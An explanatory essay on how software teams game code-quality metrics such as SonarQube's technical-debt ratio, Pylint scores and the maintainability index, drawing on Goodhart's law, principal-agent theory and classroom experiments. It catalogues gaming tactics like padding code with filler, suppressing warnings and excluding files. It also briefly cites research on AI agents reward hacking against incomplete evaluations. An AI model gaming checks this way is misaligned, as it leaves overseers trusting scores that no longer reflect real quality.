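# How software teams game code-quality metrics, and whether AI code generators do the same

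## What code-quality targets measure and what counts as gaming them

A software metric is a number that a tool computes from source code. Some metrics measure size, such as the number of lines. Others estimate qualities that nobody can count directly, above all maintainability, which is how easily someone can later understand, fix and extend the code. A metric becomes a code-quality target when a manager or customer rewards a team for reaching a certain value, ranks people by their scores, or blocks their work until they reach that value. Metric gaming means changing code, settings or reporting so that the number improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not. People may do this on purpose or without noticing.

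### How a team meets a metric

The mildest form of code-quality target is a dashboard. SonarQube, a widely used static analyzer (a tool that examines source code without running it), shows each project's problem counts, letter grades and trends on a web page. A bad grade has no consequence by itself, so the pressure it creates depends on who reads the page and what they do about it.

*Understanding quality gates*, documentation from SonarQube's maker, SonarSource, defines a quality gate as a set of conditions, each made of a metric, a comparison and a value. Code must meet every condition to pass. A team can set its systems so that a failure blocks the merge of a proposed change or stops the automated build. SonarQube's default gate has four conditions, all on new code: no new issues, human review of every new "security hotspot" (a place that might be unsafe), tests that exercise at least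 80% of the new code, and no more than 3% duplication. The testing and duplication conditions apply only to changes with at least 20 new lines. Old code does not count against a proposed change.

SonarSource also has a quality profile, which sets the rules the analyzer checks, while the gate determines whether the result is acceptable. The 2026.5 release also includes a gate for code that AI agents write or modify. According to SonarSource's *Quality gate for agentic AI*, this gate keeps the 80% and 3% thresholds and adds a check on risky third-party packages. It is more lenient than the default on maintainability, blocking only issues of medium severity or higher.

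Other targets are tied to money and careers. A manager may put a number into a performance review or bonus formula, and a customer who outsources development may write one into the contract. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft recalled that IBM wanted to count thousands of lines of code when deciding what each company earned from OS/2, the operating system they built together. A gate passes or fails one change within minutes and shows the result to the person who wrote it, while a contract figure may cover a year of work by people who never see the calculation.

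### Lines and paths

Lines of code is the oldest of these metrics. It dates from the time of punched cards, when one card usually held one line of Fortran or assembly language and a programmer's weekly output was a visible stack of cards. Tools today can count physical lines, which are lines of text, or logical lines, which are statements. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* defines physical lines as those with at least one character that is neither blank space nor part of a comment. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation for the Python measuring tool Radon, defines a logical line as containing exactly one statement. Layout affects only the physical count. In C, a loop that prints a greeting a hundred times can take up one physical line or four, depending on where the programmer puts the braces, but it has two logical lines in both cases.

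The number of lines of code is a good enough measure of a program's size, at least for telling a 10,000-line program from a 100,000-line one. It is a much weaker measure of output, because a skilled programmer can often deliver the same function in less code.

Cyclomatic complexity came out of dissatisfaction with length. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected to rules such as IBM's 50-line limit on program modules. A 50-line program made of 25 consecutive "if" constructs can have 33.5 million distinct paths through it, and nobody would test more than a few of them. McCabe's alternative treats a program as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. The complexity is then

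v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate routines, which is 1 for a single function. An if-then-else has four nodes and four edges, so v = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The result is the number of linearly independent paths, a basic set whose combinations yield every other path. McCabe also showed that nobody needs to draw the graph: the number equals the decisions in the code plus one. The program with 25 ifs scores 26. A run of plain statements scores 1, however long it is.

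McCabe designed his complexity metric to find modules that would be hard to test or maintain. His evidence was suggestive but thin. A project team supplied 24 Fortran subroutines it had found troublesome, and its ranking of them by reliability closely matched the ranking by complexity, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The metric was also a target from the start. Programmers on McCabe's projects had to calculate complexity as they wrote, and to split or redo any module that scored above 10. McCabe called this limit "reasonable, but not magical" and exempted long lists of parallel cases.

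Ten is still the default complexity limit in Pylint, a popular Python analyzer, according to its settings reference, *Standard Checkers*. It is also the top of the lowest risk band in a scheme from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre. *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser, 2007) lists the other bands: 11 to 20 is moderate risk, 21 to 50 is high risk, and anything above 50 is untestable.

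Tools differ in what they count as a decision. Radon adds one for each Python "assert" or "with" statement, on the reasoning that each hides a branch. SonarSource keeps a separate list of what counts for every language. So a limit of 10 is not quite the same from one tool to another. SonarQube's complexity figure for a whole project is basically the sum over its functions, and Heitlager and colleagues consider such sums meaningless because they rise and fall with the number of lines.

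### The maintainability index

Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed in 1992 to fold several metrics into one score. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, recounts how they did it. They took a number of Hewlett-Packard systems in C and Pascal, each between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long, and had engineers rate the maintainability of each from 1 to 100. They calculated 40 metrics for every system. Then they used regression, a statistical technique for fitting a formula to data, to find the combination that came closest to the engineers' ratings. The core of the result is

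MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC

where ln is the natural logarithm, G is cyclomatic complexity and LOC is lines of code, each an average per module. V is the Halstead volume, a measure of how much vocabulary a reader has to handle. It equals N log₂ η, where N is the total number of operators (such as plus signs) and operands (the names and values they act on), and η is the number of different ones. A higher index means more maintainable code.

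An optional term adds points for comments, the explanatory notes that a computer ignores. Heitlager and colleagues give it as + 50 sin √(2.46 COM), where COM is the share of comment lines. If COM runs from 0 to 1, the term rises from 0 for a file without comments to almost 50 for a file of only comments. The formula varies between tools. Radon uses 2.4 instead of 2.46 and converts the percentage to radians first.

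Microsoft built the index into Visual Studio, its programming environment, in 2007, without the comment term and on a new scale. The original can fall below zero without limit, and Microsoft's *Code metrics* explains that differences among negative scores were of no use to anyone. The company's version therefore stops at zero and stretches the rest to 100:

MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC) × 100 / 171)

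Visual Studio colours scores of 20 to 100 green, 10 to 19 yellow and 0 to 9 red. A function with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 50 lines loses 35.9 points for volume, 2.3 for complexity and 63.4 for length. It scores 69.4 on the old scale and 40.6 on the new one, well within the green range.

"Everything green" is a weak target in Visual Studio. Coleman, Ash and colleagues used thresholds of 85 and 65 on the old scale in *Using metrics to evaluate software system maintainability* (1994). A file without comments that scores 60 falls below both, yet it scores 35 in Visual Studio and shows green. Microsoft deliberately made green this lenient so that red would indicate a problem with high confidence, which is sensible for a warning.

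The main published criticism comes from Heitlager and colleagues, consultants at the Dutch firm Software Improvement Group, who had used the index on clients' systems for four years. They objected that a low score doesn't show what caused it or what would raise it. Most systems also have many trivial functions and a few very complex ones, and averaging hides the complex ones, where the trouble is. In their experience, the number of comments had no relation to maintainability, since many comments are disabled code or describe an earlier version. They also saw no justification for the particular constants beyond their fit to one data set.

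Van Deursen adds that the data set was small, that statistical significance was not reported, and that tool makers copied the coefficients into products for quite different languages without recalibrating them. Every ingredient also correlates with code size, so a plain line count would give much the same information and be easier to explain. In the worked example above, complexity accounts for about 2 of the 102 points lost.

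Coleman and colleagues defended the index by arguing that critics misread the purpose of such metrics, which seldom capture inherent complexity but compare one part of a system with another very well. Microsoft's *Code metrics values* likewise describes the score as the "relative ease" of maintaining code. This defence seems fair when a programmer uses the index to decide which of two files to clean up first, but it doesn't support requiring every file to meet a fixed threshold, which is how a target normally works.

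Heitlager and colleagues found that developers dismissed the index because they felt they had no control over it. Their firm's replacement model uses numbers that people can easily influence by changing the code. This makes the numbers easy to improve honestly, but it may also make them easy to game.

### Technical debt and the Pylint score

Technical debt is a metaphor from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared hasty code to a loan that somebody must later repay with interest. SonarQube turns the metaphor into minutes. Each of its rules carries an estimate of how long a violation takes to fix, and the debt is the sum of those estimates over all open maintainability issues. The technical-debt ratio sets that sum against what the code would have cost to write:

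ratio = technical debt / (cost of one line × lines of code)

By default, each line of code is assumed to take 30 minutes to write. The example project in SonarSource's documentation has 122,563 minutes of debt in 63,987 lines, so its ratio is 122,563 / (63,987 × 30), or 6.4%. The ratio determines a letter grade, which is B for this project: A is 5% or less, B is above 5% and below 10%, C is from 10% to below 20%, D is from 20% to below 50%, and E is 50% or more.

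Half an hour per line is generous, which makes an A easy to earn. At that rate a 10,000-line project can carry 250 hours of estimated repairs, about 31 working days, and keep its A. In a 2025 thread on the company's forum, *How to configure the maintainability rating?*, the user craig-landry asked why a project with 171 open issues, 56 of them high severity, had the top grade. A staff member replied that very few projects get anything other than an A or a B on their code as a whole, because in a large project the denominator is much larger than the debt. The effect is weaker for new code, where the denominator is smaller.

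Pylint computes a mark out of ten. It sorts its messages into categories, weights errors five times as heavily as the rest, and divides by the number of statements:

score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactor + convention) / statements)

"Refactor" messages suggest restructuring, and "convention" messages concern style. A fatal error, one that stops the analysis, sets the score to zero. Each error counts five times as much as a lesser message, so a file of 200 statements with two errors and ten lesser messages scores 10 − 10 × 20/200 = 9. Before version 2.13.0, scores could fall below zero, and Pylint's *Frequently Asked Questions* still has an entry for people whose code got a negative mark. The default pass threshold is 10, so a single style message is enough to fail. Teams that use the score to decide whether to accept code can set a lower threshold.

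Both metrics are densities, meaning they divide a measure of a program's faults by the amount of code. This makes large and small programs comparable, but the score then depends on the program's size as well as its faults.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper was about audits of British universities and drew on Keith Hoskin's work on accountability.

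The older wording is more useful for code because it concerns a regularity, a correlation observed under certain conditions. The maintainability index is based on such a correlation. Its formula reflects how size, vocabulary and complexity correlated with engineers' opinions of a set of Hewlett-Packard programs. The people who wrote those programs were not trying to raise the index, because it did not exist yet. A team that must raise its index works under different conditions, so a higher score may not go with more maintainable code.

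Goodhart also wrote "tend to", which the slogan leaves out. When a measure becomes a target, a correlation may weaken a little or vanish, and some teams may respond by writing better code, so we need evidence to tell which happens.

### Four responses to a target

Suppose a quality gate rejects any function with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, and a programmer has one that scores 14. At least four things can happen next.

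The programmer may notice that the function does two separate jobs and split it into two functions, each with a clear name and its own tests. This is a real improvement, and it is what McCabe had in mind when he told programmers to "recognize and modularize subfunctions".

Or the programmer may think the gate is meant to keep functions short. The function contains 13 decisions, so splitting it near the middle leaves two pieces with seven and six decisions, which score 8 and 7 and both pass. But the code has to pass a dozen variables between them, and anyone who wants to understand either piece must read both. This is misdirected effort, because the programmer meant to do what the team wanted but misunderstood what that was.

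A third programmer deliberately games the target by making the same cut in the same place because the change has to go in by Friday, despite knowing that the cut helps nobody.

The last option is to leave the function alone and change the measurement. The programmer can raise the limit to 15, put the file on a list that the analyzer skips, or add a warning suppression, a note in the code that stops the tool from reporting this case. Pylint has options to switch off any message, ignore any file and replace the scoring formula. According to SonarSource's *Code metrics*, a SonarQube administrator can change both the time assumed for writing a line of code and the boundaries between grades. Raising that time from 30 minutes to 60 would halve every technical-debt ratio, and the example project above would go from 6.4% and a B to 3.2% and an A.

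Altering the measurement is often legitimate, because analyzers raise false alarms, some rules do not suit some projects, and half an hour per line is only a default. The change counts as gaming when the new setting improves the score without describing the code any better. How easily someone can do this depends partly on who can edit the settings. Changing SonarQube's global settings requires administrator rights, but Pylint's configuration usually sits in a file next to the code, where the person who has to meet the target can edit it.

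Of the four, misdirected effort and deliberate gaming are the hardest to tell apart, because they can produce identical code. In the example, the two programmers submit the same two functions with the same scores, and the project's history records the edit but not what each programmer believed. The same problem arises with tests. Heitlager and colleagues point out that a test that runs code without checking the result still adds to coverage, the share of code that tests exercise, and that developers may raise coverage this way once they know someone is measuring it. A beginner who thinks a test only has to run without crashing will write such a test in good faith, while an expert with 79% coverage may write the same test just to reach a threshold of 80%.

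Asking programmers why they made a change only partly helps to separate deliberate gaming from misunderstanding. Someone who gamed a metric has a reason to claim they misunderstood the goal, and someone who did misunderstand it can't report a mistake they never noticed. Motives can also be mixed, as when a programmer under deadline half believes that the split improves the code. A better test is to explain what the metric is for and see whether the behavior continues. Misdirected effort should mostly stop, but deliberate gaming should continue for as long as it is rewarded, because the person already knew the metric's purpose.

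## What incentive theory and the metric formulas predict

The reward for an edit is easier to work out than the programmer's motive for making it. Economists who study pay assume that people respond to rewards and ask what a given pay rule would lead them to do. Applied to the metric formulas, this approach gives a list of edits that would raise a score without improving the code.

### Measured and unmeasured work

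Economists call the person who sets the pay the principal and the person who does the work the agent. The standard model gave the agent one task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several, only some of which the principal can measure. They had in mind proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests capture and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests miss.

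For a programmer, let m be the effort that goes into work a tool can score, such as clearing warnings, and u the effort that goes into work it cannot, such as choosing a sound design or helping a colleague. Pay follows the rule

pay = β + α × score

where β is a fixed salary, α is the reward per point, and the score equals m plus some random error. In the simplest version, the programmer finds both kinds of work equally tiring, so the personal cost depends only on the total, m + u. Moving an hour from u to m then costs the programmer nothing and raises the expected pay. This holds for any α above zero, however small, so the programmer moves every hour and u falls to zero.

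In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary (α = 0) is the best contract if the project is worthless without the unmeasured work. They assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a salaried programmer still puts in some hours, doesn't mind how they are divided, and is willing to divide them as the employer wishes. The published proof concerns a home-remodelling contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

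The all-or-nothing result holds only if the two kinds of work are perfectly interchangeable. In the general version, effort shifts gradually. Each extra unit of measured work displaces k units of unmeasured work, where k reflects how strongly the two compete for the programmer's time and energy. If the employer values a unit of measured work at B₁ and a unit of unmeasured work at B₂, each extra unit the reward induces has a net value of B₁ − kB₂. With B₁ = 3 and B₂ = 5, the employer gains 2 per extra unit when k is 0.2 and loses 1 when k is 0.8.

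The value of k can also be negative. A programmer who has to understand a module to clear its warnings may then find it easier to redesign, in which case rewarding the score increases both kinds of work. Code-quality targets are therefore not always harmful in the model. Their effect depends on whether scored work crowds out unscored work or makes it easier, which is a factual question about programming that the theory doesn't settle.

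The measured work in this model is real, though, and clearing warnings has some value even when a team overdoes it, whereas gaming a metric raises the score without that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom say in a footnote that if the agent can manipulate the measure, and doing so wastes resources, the best reward balances that waste against the honest effort the reward also brings. Another footnote mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own performance rating.

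Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove, under stated axioms, that an agent optimized against an incomplete evaluation puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out.

### Austin's account of harmful measurement

In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), Robert Austin built a similar model and interviewed eight experts on software measurement. The book is about what he calls dysfunction, in which the numbers improve but the organization does worse at its actual goal.

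Austin separates measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant to inform managers. Informational measurement works best when people behave as if nobody were measuring them. But managers can use the same number for either purpose. A figure showing that a project is late can help a manager decide when to add staff or who gets a raise. Workers know this, and unless trust is unusually high, they prepare for the possibility that the number will count for or against them. By this reasoning, a SonarQube dashboard can become a target without any formal reward once programmers suspect that their manager looks at it.

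Managers often compare metrics to the instruments in a cockpit. In Austin's version, gremlins work the wing flaps and the fuel flow, and they also control what the instruments show because they fear the pilot will replace them. The instruments may therefore look fine even as the plane flies into a mountain.

Dysfunction becomes possible when a measure is imperfect and the people it covers react to it. An organization can avoid it either by using a measure so complete that nobody can subvert it, which Austin regards as a special case, or by making it unthinkable to use the measure to judge people. Code metrics are not complete enough to prevent subversion, since none of those described so far checks whether a function's name accurately describes what the function does.

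The model also includes a customer, who wants the worker's effort divided in a certain proportion. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) gives the example of 40% cooking and 60% cleaning. A worker who wants to please the customer, and knows what the customer wants, will choose roughly that mix without any bonus. A manager who can measure every critical part of the job, which Austin calls full supervision, can get more effort in the right proportions. Under partial supervision, the manager measures only some parts, and the worker may work harder but on the wrong things. Whether the customer is better off depends on whether the gain from the extra effort exceeds the loss from misdirecting it.

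Austin has two explanations for why managers keep such systems. They may mistake partial supervision for full supervision or, more cynically, they may want a rising number because it makes them look good to their own bosses.

Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, two software consultants, wrote in the foreword to Austin's book that dysfunction "is not an exception to the rule; it is the rule". Austin is more cautious in his preface, where he also asks which conditions allow measurement to succeed. He bases his answers mainly on the model. The interviews show what experts believed about measurement, but not how often programmers distort it.

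### Useless and harmful optimization

A target can fail mildly or badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put the difference into a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

G is the true goal, M is the measure, and ξ is the gap between them. Someone who cannot see G picks the options with the highest M. Under a weak Goodhart's law, pushing M higher eventually stops improving G but doesn't reduce it. Under a strong one, pushing M past some point lowers G, so stopping there is better than optimizing further.

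Which of these happens depends on how often the gap is extremely large. If the gap follows a bell curve, extreme gaps are very rare, most top scorers are good, and the correlation between M and G among them weakens only slowly. If extreme gaps are more common than extremely good options, most top scorers owe their scores mainly to the gap, and the correlation turns negative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough safety limit for gaps of this dangerous kind. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, selecting a share of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is about the top half of the options. At 0.99, it is the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, which a maintainability metric is unlikely to reach.

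These figures assume that the gap is unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and also finds a "benign" case, in which the measure stops tracking the goal among top scorers but the goal keeps rising. The paper also gives an example in which the goal falls to its minimum.

Both papers treat optimization as a choice among existing options, which fits a manager ranking finished projects better than a programmer trying to pass a quality gate. The programmer can write new code with the score in mind. If a trivial edit can change the score a lot, the programmer will find large gaps between score and quality more often than chance would. Some of these edits are merely useless, like spreading one statement over three lines. Others do damage, since six hundred lines of filler waste the time of everyone who later reads them,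 and a hidden warning may have been about a real bug.

### The arithmetic of a better grade

Suppose a system has 1,000 lines of code and 2,400 minutes of estimated technical debt. At SonarQube's default of 30 minutes per line, its technical-debt ratio is 2,400 / (30 × 1,000), or 8%, which earns a B. The team needs an A, and the boundary is 5%. There are at least five ways to get there:

| Change | Debt (minutes) | Lines | Minutes per line | Ratio |
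|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 1,000 | 30 | 8% |
| Fix 900 minutes' worth of problems | 1,500 | 1,000 | 30 | 5% |
| Add 600 lines of filler that trigger no warnings | 2,400 | 1,600 | 30 | 5% |
| Suppress warnings worth 900 minutes | 1,500 | 1,000 | 30 | 5% |
| Exclude a 200-line file with 1,200 minutes of debt | 1,200 | 800 | 30 | 5% |
| Raise the assumed cost of a line | 2,400 | 1,000 | 48 | 5% |

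(SonarSource lists exactly 5% under both A and B, so a careful team would add a 601st line.)

Only the repairs improve the code, and by the tool's estimate they take 15 hours, while the other changes might take minutes. Repairing the problems and suppressing the warnings produce identical figures, so nobody can tell from the ratio which the team did.

At the 5% limit for an A, each clean line makes room for 1.5 minutes of debt (5% of 30 minutes), so 600 lines of filler make room for 900 minutes. The same formula gives a programmer under this target a reason to leave dead code in place. Deleting 200 lines of obsolete code that had no warnings raises the ratio to 2,400 / (30 × 800), or 10%, and drops the grade from B to C.

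Because SonarQube counts physical lines, wrapping long statements until 1,000 lines become 1,600 has the same effect as the filler.

The maintainability index instead rises when functions get shorter. In the earlier example, a function with a volume of 1,000, a complexity of 10 and 50 lines scored 69.4 on the original scale. Suppose a programmer splits it in half by moving the second half into a new function. Ignoring the extra line or two for the new function's header and the call, each half has 25 lines, and the line-count term alone adds 16.2 × ln 2, or about 11.2 points. That is 6.6 points on Microsoft's 0-to-100 scale. If the volume also halves, that adds another 3.6 raw points, and dividing the nine decisions into five and four adds about one. Each half now scores roughly 85, the higher of the two thresholds that Coleman and colleagues used, but the system is no simpler, because it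 does the same work with one more function call to follow.

Measurements of real programs support van Deursen's point that the index mostly tracks length. Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025) analyzes 730,000 methods (functions that belong to a class) from 47 Java projects. Estimating volume and complexity from the number of lines, instead of measuring them, changes the index by less than 10% for 99.7% of the methods.

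Because the original index uses averages, a team can also raise it without changing the difficult code. If a codebase has ten functions of 50 lines each, adding ten trivial two-line functions lowers the average length to 26 lines, which adds 10.6 points through the size term.

Pylint's score, like the technical-debt ratio, improves when a team adds clean code. A file of 100 statements with 20 minor messages scores 10 − 10 × 20/100, or 8.0. Adding 100 statements that trigger no messages raises the score to 9.0, and another 200 raise it to 9.5. Pylint divides by statements rather than lines, so wrapping doesn't help here. Padding can't raise the score to 10 while any message remains, so a team that keeps the default pass threshold of 10 gains nothing from filler but has a strong incentive to switch messages off.

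### Patterns to expect, and what would limit them

The metric formulas show which edits would improve a score, but not whether anyone makes them. Each prediction below depends on how much effort the edit takes the programmer, who would notice it, and whether it worsens another metric.

**Padding the denominator.** Padding should appear wherever a score divides problems by size, mostly in small projects that are close to a grade boundary. Halving a ratio this way always means doubling the code. SonarSource's example project, with 63,987 lines and a ratio of 6.4%, would need about 17,700 lines of filler to reach 5%, and a reviewer could hardly miss them. (Where a manager rewards lines of code directly, there is no boundary to stop at and every extra line pays.)

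Other metrics would catch some padding too. In most languages, SonarQube's duplicate detector looks for at least 100 matching tokens (words and symbols) in a row, spread over at least 10 lines, ignoring differences in indentation and quoted text. Repeatedly pasting the same block would soon exceed the default gate's 3% limit on duplication in new code. The gate's coverage condition is easier to meet, because a single test can execute a long run of plain statements.

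Any limit on a single function's length or complexity can lead programmers to split code just to get under it. Splitting a function takes little effort, because many editors can do it automatically, and it is easy to defend in review, because it is often good advice. To judge the split, a reviewer has to read both pieces and ask whether either makes sense alone.

Measuring total complexity across the whole project would discourage needless splits, but it would discourage useful ones too. Every function starts at 1, so the earlier split of a 14 into an 8 and a 7 raises the total to 15. A limit on the number of parameters would catch pieces that pass a dozen variables between them, but developers could get around it by bundling the variables into one object.

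**Moving complexity to where the tool does not count it.** A programmer can replace a chain of decisions with a table of values, a configuration file or a database query. This takes some skill, so it should be less common than splitting. It should also be harder to judge, because the result may be clearer than the original. Where complexity goes uncounted depends on the language. SonarSource's COBOL analyzer adds to a program's complexity for each IF and WHEN, except those in a copybook, a file of shared text that programs include. Moving decisions into a copybook would therefore lower the count.

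Better metric design can close some of these gaps. In *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, Campbell writes that SonarSource designed a newer metric, cognitive complexity, on the assumption that developers would try to improve whatever the company measured. It adds more for a decision nested inside another than for one that stands alone, and counts a whole "switch" statement, a list of parallel cases, only once. One of Campbell's examples, a function that adds up prime numbers using one loop inside another, scores 4 for cyclomatic complexity and 7 for cognitive complexity. If a programmer moves the inner loop into its own function that tests whether a number is prime, the total cyclomatic complexity rises from 4 to 6, but the total cognitive complexity falls from 7 to 6. Most programmers would call that edit an improvement, and the newer metric rewards it. But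 it would also reward moving an arbitrary nested block, because the nesting count starts again in the new function.

**Silencing the tool** should be the most common shortcut where programmers control their own settings. One comment can remove a warning, however hard the underlying problem is to fix. Code review is the main limit, since a colleague can see the suppression in the proposed change and ask for a reason. But many warnings are false alarms, so a reviewer who sees dozens of justified suppressions may stop asking. A team could track the number of suppressions as a separate metric, which would make the shortcut visible but would also count against programmers who suppress only false alarms.

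**Narrowing what the tool scans.** Excluding a file improves the score when its debt per line is worse than the project's average, so incentive theory predicts that teams will exclude their worst code first. In the table, the excluded file holds a fifth of the lines and half of the debt. SonarQube also lets users define which code counts as new, so a team can change the definition to leave a gate on new code with less to check. These changes are rarer than suppressions, but a single one can move a whole project's score, so they should matter most in large systems, where padding is impractical. Restricting who can edit the settings would stop programmers from making these changes, but not a manager who also wants the grade.

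Using several metrics at once helps against padding and splitting, which tend to improve one number at the expense of another. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose that future work study combined measures, which they hope would be more robust than any single one. Combining metrics would do much less against exclusion, because leaving out a bad file removes its warnings, duplicated lines and untested code all at once. A larger set of metrics may therefore only make exclusion more attractive.

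Professional pride is harder to put into a formula. The agents in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model do some useful work without a bonus, and those in Austin's model care about the customer. Such people may refuse to add filler even when nobody would notice. But Austin also argues that external rewards can weaken this internal motivation. If so, a strong target would weaken one of the things that discourages people from gaming it.

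Ownership should also affect gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer owns an asset whose value is hard to measure, strong rewards for output lead workers to neglect the asset. A codebase is such an asset. The same target should produce more gaming from a supplier who hands the code over at the end of a contract than from programmers who expect to maintain it for years, because those programmers will have to read their own filler.

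## Experiments that gave programmers a score to reach

Researchers can set a target and compare the code people write with and without it to see whether programmers make the edits that the metric formulas reward.

### Goals set in words

In 1974, Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman published an experiment in which programmers worked on the same task with different objectives, such as readable code or efficient code. Basili recalls in *A Personal Perspective on the Evolution of Empirical Software Engineering* that people tried to meet the goal they were given, and that those given no instructions seemed to aim for performance. So programmers whose manager sets no target still pursue a goal, though perhaps not the one the manager would have chosen.

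Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development* reports a 5-to-1 difference in program size between teams and a 2.6-to-1 difference in the time they took. Construx, a software consultancy, treats these figures as a sign of how much productivity varies, but teams with different objectives should write different programs even if they are equally able. The figures also suggest a problem with paying programmers by the line, since one team used five times as much code as another for the same project.

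The experiment shows that goals affect where people put their effort. It can't show what they do when a tool computes the score, because readability has no formula that a team could satisfy by adding filler.

### Penalties and prizes

In *Carrot and Stick approaches revisited when managing Technical Debt*, Crespo, Gonzalez-Escribano and Piattini (2021) examined whether penalties or rewards work better against technical debt, a question from an industry survey by Terese Besker and colleagues. They studied students at the University of Valladolid in Spain, who work in teams of three or four for eight or nine weeks to design a system and program part of it in Java. In 2017–18 the instructors set up a SonarQube server and encouraged everyone to use it, but by the end of the course the students had not run a single analysis. In other introductory courses, a system displayed SonarQube's findings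 but attached no reward to them, and students similarly neglected the quality issues while working hard on getting the right answer.

The next year, the Valladolid instructors added a penalty. A team lost 10% of its mark for code if its project failed a quality gate, and 5% if it got a warning. The instructors had based the gate on earlier students' projects and considered it a minimum. Of 13 projects, six failed, six got a warning and one passed.

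In 2019–20 a contest replaced the penalty. To enter, a team had to pass the same gate and program every function in the assignment. A web page ranked the teams and updated after each scan, using the rule

score = technical-debt ratio + share of duplicated code + bug rate + vulnerability rate

where the last two terms reflect the estimated time to repair potential bugs and security weaknesses. Lower scores were better, and zero was perfect. The top three teams gained 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 points on an assignment marked out of ten.

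Eleven of the 14 teams that submitted a project qualified, compared with one of 13 the year before. Five teams tied at zero early in the contest and spent the rest of it competing on the tie-breaking rules.

Crespo and colleagues conclude that rewards work better than penalties, but the two years differed in other ways too. Code was worth only three of the assignment's ten points, and the worst possible penalty was 0.3 points. A team could sensibly ignore SonarQube and work on its design documents and diagrams, which earned the other seven. First prize was worth three times the worst penalty. The contest also had a public ranking and quick feedback, and it took place during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Two years of data aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences.

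Crespo and colleagues describe a cleaner comparison, from a course in C programming. Students submitted their programs to an online judge, a system that marks code automatically. In the contest, the judge scored each program on its cyclomatic complexity and displayed a leaderboard. Students could resubmit as often as they liked, and only their lowest complexity counted. The experimenters randomly divided 35 students into two groups, so it is unlikely that one group simply had better programmers. They also divided the six weeks into two periods. Across all the problems combined, complexity was lower under the contest conditions.

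Prause and Jarke, in *Gamification for Enforcing Coding Conventions*, reported in 2015 on two teams of postgraduate developers, nine people in Team A and eight in Team B. The teams built separate web applications over 47 working days. Coding conventions are shared rules about matters such as layout and comments, which make one programmer's code look like another's. Checkstyle, a static analyzer for Java, counted violations of these rules, and each file received a score:

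file score = max(−10, 10 − 10 × violations / non-empty lines)

A developer's personal score was an average over the files they had worked on, with more weight for larger files and larger contributions. If every member of a team reached 9, which allows one violation per ten lines, the whole team gained a third of a grade on the project. Otherwise, only the team's two highest scorers received the increase.

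Prause and Jarke chose a group reward because they expected teammates to pressure and help one another. In an earlier experiment, they had offered several dozen euros to the top developer in a student lab, but the prize attracted little interest because only one person could win. The fallback prize therefore went to two people. In the Valladolid instructors' earlier contests, by contrast, students competed harder when only the top three gained anything than when every rank earned points.

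Team A had the target for the first half of the project. Its average stayed near 5 until the last few days before the deadline, then jumped to a perfect 10. Over the same weeks, Team B had no target and fell from about 5 to 3. Once it had the target, Team B climbed to 9 in two and a half weeks and then stayed between 9 and 10. Each team was ahead of the other when its own period with the target ended, so a difference in talent can't explain both rises.

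After the reward ended, Team A's score fell by only about 15%, which Prause and Jarke take as a sign that some habits had lasted. But the score covers old code as well as new, so clean old code would keep it high for a while. Assuming nobody touched the old code, a fall from 10 to 8.5 means that new code scored about 7 if the codebase had doubled, which would be a lasting gain over the original 5. If the codebase had grown by only half, new code scored 5.5, and the team had almost returned to its old habits.

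### What the rewards left out

Crespo and colleagues compared 11 projects from the penalty year with 13 from the contest year on eight SonarQube metrics. Their effect size measure ranges from 0 to nearly 1, and they count 0.5 or more as large.

| Metric | Role in the contest | Contest year against penalty year | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical-debt ratio | Part of the score | Better | 0.85 |
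| Duplicated lines | Part of the score | Better | 0.60 |
| Security repair time per line | Part of the score | Better | 0.39 |
| Bug repair time per line | Part of the score | No clear difference | 0.15 |
| Code smells per line | Severity breaks ties | Better | 0.60 |
| Comment density | Breaks ties, last in order | Higher | 0.40 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per line | Breaks ties | Higher, but could be chance | 0.36 |
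| Cognitive complexity per line | Breaks ties | Higher | 0.73 |

"Code smells" are SonarQube's maintainability issues. The debt ratio adds up the time needed to fix them, so the rows for debt and smells largely reflect the same change. Five of the eight metrics improved significantly by the usual standard, which is a probability below 5% that chance alone would produce the difference. With eight tests, however, the threshold should be stricter. The results for debt, smells and duplication would remain significant after a standard correction, but those for security and comments, both at 3%, would not.

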